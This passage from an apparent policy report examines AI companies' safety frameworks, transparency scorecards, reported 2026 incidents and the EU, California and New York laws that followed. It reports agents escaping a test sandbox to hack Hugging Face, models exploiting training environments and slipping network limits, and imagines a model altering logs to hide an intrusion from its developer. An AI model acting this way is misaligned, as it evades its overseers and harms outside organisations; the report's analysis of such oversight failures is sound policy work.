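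Meta's framework takes competitors into account less openly. It sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, according to the text that METR quotes. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique. This makes the threshold easier to stay under as other companies' models become more dangerous. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools of 2021, although OpenAI does consider other companies' releases when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. Meta does promise to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

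xAI commits itself to the least of the five. It describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", and METR found no conditions for halting development in its framework. On the other hand, xAI puts more weight on numerical benchmarks than most developers, so outsiders could check its models against them if it published every score.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework a few months later. Making safety measures depend on what competitors do became more common among the five companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI now do this explicitly.

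### What the scorecards measure

Several groups grade developers, but each measures something different, so their results are easy to misread. The most relevant assessment here, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the texts of twelve frameworks as ways of holding companies to account. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would score 54%, three times the current median, which puts the median at about 18%. Almost half of what the assessment covers therefore appears in no company's framework. Vague commitments were a particular problem, because they made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

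The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score how much a company discloses about its data, computing power, model and users. The average score was 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. In the later edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies changed less than these averages suggest, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the decline is large, and companies seem to have disclosed less about their models during the year in which more of them published safety frameworks describing their plans for severe risks.

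The index can't show whether a model is safe. A company could disclose a reckless training process in full and score well.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. To limit the influence of its own views, the institute asks a panel of independent experts to assign the grades, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic had the best overall grade in both December 2024 and December 2025, but its grade rose only from C to C+.

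In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute wrote that these frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute praised Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits but urged the company to reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its framework.

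Companies seem to have improved their written frameworks when a law was about to require them, which supports the institutionalization reading. None of these groups can see how a company behaves when following its framework would cost it money. The best evidence of that is what developers did after a model came close to a threshold.

### Thresholds reached before the summer of 2026

Anthropic faced this situation first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it did not say the model had definitely crossed the threshold. A cautious reader of the policy would have wanted Anthropic to act before the evidence was conclusive, as it did.

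Anthropic applied its safeguards on time, but eight days earlier it had made one of them easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the third level's security standard, so the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against certain employees with access to the systems that process them.

OpenAI took similar precautions over biology in 2025 and over cybersecurity in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that category. In these cases the frameworks worked roughly as intended. A test result or an unresolved doubt led developers to strengthen their safeguards, and they still released the model. The measures were a real burden, but no developer had to give up a product or let a competitor get far ahead.

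### The agent incidents and the pauses that followed

Most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, a stage the frameworks covered less thoroughly. In July, while OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, agents taking the test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that the agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all with reduced refusals for hacking requests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

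There had been signs two months earlier, when models that OpenAI was training learned to exploit their training environment, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Anadolu Agency reported that three organizations were affected. More than one developer had therefore tested models' hacking abilities in environments that were not secure enough to contain a model that could hack.

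OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several kinds of work in the following months. Much of it involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results.

| When | What stopped | How long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The breach, and possible Critical hacking ability in Astra |
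| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | More evidence needed on alignment and security |
| From August | Work on Astra and other hacking-related research below the new security standard | Until each part met the standard | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model got past network restrictions during training |
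| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests |
| From 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks | Safety work, unrelated to any incident |

The first three rows are based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a later post on Astra. The length of the September halt comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese outlet IT之家. The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its delay had nothing to do with security incidents.

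### Whether the frameworks caused the pauses

OpenAI's Astra offers the strongest case for the frameworks. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had defined this level of danger more than a year earlier and had written that it would require safeguards during development. Without that written commitment, the company might have treated Astra's results only as a commercial success.

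On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took over a computer through a browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

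It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule about halting. The framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra in August, under controls it was still introducing. It could reply that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. When it did, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while officially lacking adequate safeguards. A company that decides when to classify its own model can always arrange this, whether or not OpenAI meant to.

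OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and the definition it applied to Astra on 1 September was essentially the one from 2025. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training rules as still unfinished.

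OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to repair its research environments, although its 2025 framework does not require a pause after an incident. OpenAI wrote the framework mainly for models it planned to deploy, including large internal deployments, and it is debatable whether a test with hundreds of agents counts as a deployment. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also told reporters that the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This is plausible, since the results for Astra arrived at about the same time, but the breach clearly determined when OpenAI paused training.

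The September halt followed the same pattern. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that one compromised component could not give a model access to the internet. On 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, a model in training used a misconfiguration of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, to get limited access. This showed a gap in the controls, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The response was quick and expensive, and capability thresholds had little to do with it.

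OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test can prevent a release. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its authorized scope. In a simulated test based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra had never tried. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed on staying within scope. OpenAI's framework provides for holding back such a model, because its safeguards against misalignment include evidence that the model follows instructions and respects limits. But OpenAI made the decision in the same month as another escape, when Congress was already investigating the first, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the caution came from the framework.

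The record suggests that thresholds have led fairly reliably to stronger safeguards, while the longest and broadest pauses followed incidents. A weeks-long training pause prompted by a test result, with no breach in the news, would be much better evidence that frameworks can restrain development. Anthropic's six-week delay might be such a case, but the company has not tied it to a threshold.

The frameworks do better on the indicator for release decisions than they would have at the end of 2024, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release and withheld its successor. But both cases come from OpenAI, and the standard for "lasting" was several cases from more than one developer.

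Some of the changes may last because OpenAI has built equipment and routines around them, though a future management could still abandon them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI has since built a control room that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

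OpenAI's September post also proposed that developers write a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear and aviation companies already write safety cases. This is more demanding than a capability threshold, because training should wait until someone has made a convincing argument for safety, rather than continue unless a test finds danger. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, and the company would still be judging its own arguments.

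### Promises that depend on competitors

News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with whether they could reliably monitor the model. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. The same problem had led Anthropic to weaken its pledge.

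They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity is easy to compute and harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model could help a terrorist. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

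Anthropic's chief executive had proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours earlier. Within a year, the two developers with the longest-standing frameworks had both argued that one company cannot be expected to bear the burden of caution alone. They may well be right, but they were also admitting that voluntary frameworks were weakest where they mattered most, which explains why both were now asking for rules that would apply to their competitors.

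### How the EU turned part of the promises into law

EU law already applies some of these rules to everyone who sells the most capable models in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models, to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail the Act leaves out about how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

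The Code's chapter on safety and security closely resembles a company framework. Its rule on thresholds, which METR quotes, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no tier above Critical, so after Astra it did not define what level of hacking ability would require still stronger measures. If OpenAI used the same two tiers to comply with the Code, it would have to add a third.

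In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and the Californian law on publishing frameworks (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal decisions. The new document includes risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The 2025 Preparedness Framework had no separate category for loss of control and covered it under AI self-improvement and several topics for further research. To comply with the law, OpenAI thus brought back a risk it had chosen to leave out, which no scorecard or campaign had led it to do.

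The EU AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, using the fines and powers over the European market that the Act gives it. This is a clear advance on the Seoul commitments in legal basis and penalties. The Code still lets each company choose its own tiers and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator therefore has to judge whether a developer set sensible thresholds, which requires staff who understand the models about as well as the developer's own staff do.

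## What state transparency laws require and how companies have complied

EU law binds American developers only when they sell in Europe. In the United States, the states turned company promises into legal duties. The first attempt, California's SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also selects models by size. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed a heavily rewritten version in March 2026.

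### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

The comparison below uses the text of the bills: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and, for the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE as amended, in force 1 January 2027 |
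|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's own framework | The company's own framework |
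| Publication | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same |
| Incident reports | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same |
| Audits | Yearly, by a third party, from 2026 | None | None |
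| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training starts | None | None |
| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Attorney general may seek civil penalties | Same, and the act gives private parties no right to sue |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or threaten public safety | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register |

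The safety standard changed the most. Under SB 1047, a court could have compared a developer's precautions with those of companies that had built equally powerful models, and found them inadequate. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a developer chooses its thresholds and safeguards, publishes them, and must then follow them, so it can comply with the law even if its framework is weak.

SB 1047 would also have applied earlier in a model's development. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect against hackers and state in writing when it would shut everything down, including the training run and every copy it controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. This requirement, which neither later law includes, would have given California some of the information about frontier development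 that the federal government gave up in 2025.

Newsom has since revisited part of the bill he vetoed. In the autumn of 2026, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Hochul has said that New York could require one, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

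### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and RAISE define a critical safety incident in the same way. A developer must report any of these:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage
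- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach falls under any item on this list. Nobody has publicly reported that it caused injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could make it reportable. OpenAI could argue that agents that break out of a test environment have not necessarily deceived anyone, or that a test of hacking ability was designed to provoke hacking. A regulator could answer that the test was not designed to make agents evade OpenAI's own monitoring.

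SB 1047 would have covered some near misses that the later laws do not, and regulators can learn from such incidents before anyone dies. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

### One invented incident under both laws

Suppose Larch, a fictional Californian developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue, sells a frontier model to customers in New York and also uses it to maintain its own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices that the model has altered its activity logs. By 5 p.m. the security team has good reason to believe that the model did this to hide from Larch's monitoring that it had broken into a water utility's control system. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday the team learns that the model could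 change the chemical dosing of the water.

| Deadline | Whom Larch must tell | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | Both laws allow 24 hours after the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 March, 5 p.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE allows 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
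| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 allows 15 days after discovery |

The two states require the same short report, which Larch can correct later. Larch gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in plain words, and says whether it involved internal use of the model. The emergency warning does not replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) points out, so Larch's lawyers have two New York filings due on the same Thursday.

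SB 53 does not define "discovery", so if Larch took until Friday to confirm that the model had meant to mislead it, the company might claim that it had until 20 March to report. Under RAISE, the reporting period starts once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which makes a slow internal investigation less useful as an excuse.

Neither law requires Larch to warn the utility, switch off the model or tell the public, though other laws might. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. People outside government would probably first learn of the incident from the states' annual summaries at the start of 2028, ten months later. California's summary and the part of New York's that covers incidents must be anonymized and aggregated, so Larch's name would not appear.

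If Larch missed the deadlines, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If Larch's revenue were $400 million, it would have to file the same incident reports, but the penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers. The facts about the logs matter even more, because if the model had broken into the utility without hiding anything from Larch, and nobody had been hurt, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to either state. It would still have to send both states a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and those summaries are also confidential.

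### California's first year

Publication is the easiest duty to check, and the leading developers have published frameworks, including one that OpenAI wrote partly for this law. But California's legislators wrote in the bill that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law changed what a company does. The law did add the risk of a penalty for a large developer that withdraws or ignores its framework.

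Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers reported in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services must summarize these reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports from that date, because SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. The amended RAISE Act does not protect these employees.

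According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing Astra without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control, and said this may have violated SB 53. Before 2026, critics could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments no later than a model's release.

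The allegation also points to an incentive for developers' lawyers to prefer vague wording under SB 53. OpenAI was open to the allegation because it had made a specific promise. xAI lists only methods it "may utilize", so a watchdog has much less basis for alleging a violation. The state has little power to object to such wording, because the law requires a framework to describe the company's approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for that approach. RAISE requires a description "in detail", which may help a little.

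California's largest enforcement action so far does not seem to depend on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. At the end of that month, he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the company's security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

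The suit reportedly claims public nuisance and unfair competition, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* gives the fullest account of those claims. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations.

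Bonta had good reasons to rely on older law. The July breach may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. The law also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it. SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so complying with it would be no defence. On the indicator for penalties, the suit shows that a state authority is willing to act against a frontier developer, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the transparency law works. If OpenAI did report some of those incidents under SB 53, the reports evidently left many questions open, because Bonta was still using subpoenas to ask them in the autumn.

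### New York builds an office

New York gave its law more administrative support than California gave its own. RAISE created an office within the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). On 10 November 2026, the office opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Each developer must name its owners and provide three contacts, and privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. Registration lasts at most two years.

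RAISE bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share of the office's costs. This is the closest thing to a licence in any of the three texts, but the office cannot refuse a company because its models are dangerous. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

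The fees may matter more than the penalty. The companies DIGIT oversees must cover the cost of administering the law, which protects the office from budget cuts. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, depend on money that ministers or Congress can redirect. Relying on fees could also make DIGIT reluctant to upset the companies, though they can't choose a different regulator or lawfully withhold payment.

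DIGIT is still small. Marc Gilman became its first full-time employee in September, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, joining department staff who were already working on the law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more full-time staff were due. New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Under current guidance, companies have 30 days after each quarter to file their summaries of internal risk, so the summaries for the first quarter of 2027 should arrive by the end of April.

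New York also started a testing programme at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital and more than 80 scientists. Its centre will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore cannot test models before deployment the way the British and American institutes do, and RAISE gives it no right to see an unreleased model.

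### Whether the laws consolidated the promises or weakened the rules

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Supporters of the consolidation view can say he was right. Hochul described RAISE as part of "a unified benchmark" in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, lawyers who advise companies also expected the RAISE amendments to bring two of the largest states to largely the same framework for frontier developers.

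New York copied most of California's definitions word for word, then shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and added registration, fees and higher penalties for repeated violations. It also let DIGIT write rules and consider further disclosure requirements. California's emergency office has no comparable power. The state's technology department must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but legislators would have to make any changes. New York's law is therefore somewhat less likely to become outdated.

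Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring the annual independent audits that Tam describes. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. SB 1047 also contained an audit requirement. So did the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but the amended act does not. In California, SB 813 deals with independent verifiers and AB 1405 with AI auditors. This attention to the quality of auditors suggests that legislators expect safety frameworks to last.

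Although SB 53 turned promises into duties, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore prevents a company from breaking its promises quietly, but the company can still weaken them. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge, the most important promise in any framework, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which the law allowed.

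Those who see a retreat complain that no developer has to meet a standard, that the penalties are trivial, and that the industry accepted only rules it found tolerable. The first complaint is correct for SB 53 and RAISE, except that developers must meet any standard they set for themselves.

The complaint about penalties is mostly correct. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and only just counts as large. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute could have faced $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. But that bill allowed those sums only for violations that hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a missing document or a late report that caused no harm, SB 53's $1 million is the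 stricter penalty. Both later laws count each violation separately, so a company that ignored them for years could owe much more.

There is good evidence of industry influence in New York. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and sponsor Alex Bores negotiated to keep several provisions. Hochul gave a different reason, writing that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two explanations can both be true,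 since companies that want a weaker law usually call the stronger one vague.

*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, from Steptoe, also notes that earlier California proposals included a kill switch and third-party audits. But a bill that never took effect is a poor baseline for measuring loss. At the end of 2024, no state required frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents, and by 2027 three will have laws of this kind. Since then, the states' legal basis and penalties have improved, which is the clearest evidence of institutionalization in the United States. The retreat reading is right about what the laws leave out. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE lets an official delay a model's release, so they offer very little to someone who mainly wants to stop the release of a dangerous model.

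### Attempts to undo state law by executive means

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president cannot override state laws without Congress or the courts, so the order relies on litigation, funding and pressure. Mondaq reports that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.

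The FTC's proposed statement rests on the theory that when a state requires a model to alter truthful answers, it forces the developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. That theory would be hard to apply to SB 53 or RAISE, because both laws regulate what a company publishes and reports, not what its models answer.

A lawsuit based on interstate commerce might have better prospects, particularly against California. RAISE covers only models with a connection to New York, while SB 53 has no such limit and may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The government could also argue that compelled safety disclosures violate companies' freedom of speech. Developers had voluntarily published similar documents for years, which would make the burden harder to prove but wouldn't settle the constitutional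 question.

Both laws also allow the federal government to take over incident reporting without a lawsuit. If a federal rule set requirements at least as strict as the state's, state officials could let developers comply with the federal rule instead. The mandatory reporting that Clayton said his Force was considering might qualify, but a voluntary arrangement with no deadlines would not.

Executive Order 14365 did not stop the states that had already committed to transparency laws. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, New York opened its portal the following November, and SB 53 stayed in force. The order's effect on states that had not yet acted is harder to measure. In February 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill to make frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill's requirements were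 close to California's. Such a letter costs far less than a lawsuit and does not depend on a judge's ruling, and it may well be more effective in a state whose leaders belong to the president's party.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It has little to do with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Trump's order criticized the act specifically, and Colorado later rewrote it. Federal pressure may have influenced the rewrite, which is sometimes cited as the order's main success, but opponents within the state had been working on one for much longer. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the act, and legislators had postponed it to June 2026 before the order existed.

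Colorado and New York each rewrote their law after the governor signed it but before companies had to comply. On Patashnik's account, laws are vulnerable in this period because few people have invested in the rules yet, and every business that dislikes them knows the deadline for getting them changed. SB 53 took effect only three months after it was signed. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so companies that object to them have at least another year to lobby.

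## What bills, hearings and votes in Congress show

Congress can override state law, so the rules in California, New York and Illinois have lasted partly because it has not agreed on a replacement. Members have talked about AI often since 2025, but some of that activity is much better evidence of what Congress supports than the rest. A committee chairman can call a hearing on almost any subject, and nobody has to vote. A bill is slightly better evidence because it puts its sponsors' position in writing, yet most bills die in committee. A recorded vote makes members choose, although their reasons may have little to do with the question. A statute is the best evidence, since both chambers and normally the president must accept the same text.

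### The vote of 99 to 1

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had floated the idea at a hearing in May (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The first version would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules keep most provisions that don't affect federal money out of a budget bill, and under a later version, states that kept their AI rules would have lost access to federal subsidies. These included $42 billion for broadband, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members.

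The White House and the Republican leaders of both chambers supported the moratorium at first, but other Republicans defeated it. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of lobbying by conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. The activist Mike Davis denounced an "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's show and says he texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation and seventeen Republican governors also opposed the measure. Some Republican senators thought their own states had useful AI rules and didn't want to put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

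Cruz spent the last weekend negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organizations warned that this clause might still defeat the child safety laws. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Blackburn abandoned the deal when Cruz would not remove the clause. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision.

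The margin overstates the opposition. Hours earlier, reporters expected about three Republican senators to vote against Cruz, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. Republicans held 53 seats, so three defections would have produced a tie, which defeats an amendment. Once Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium was probably lost, and few senators wanted to be on record defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against removing it.

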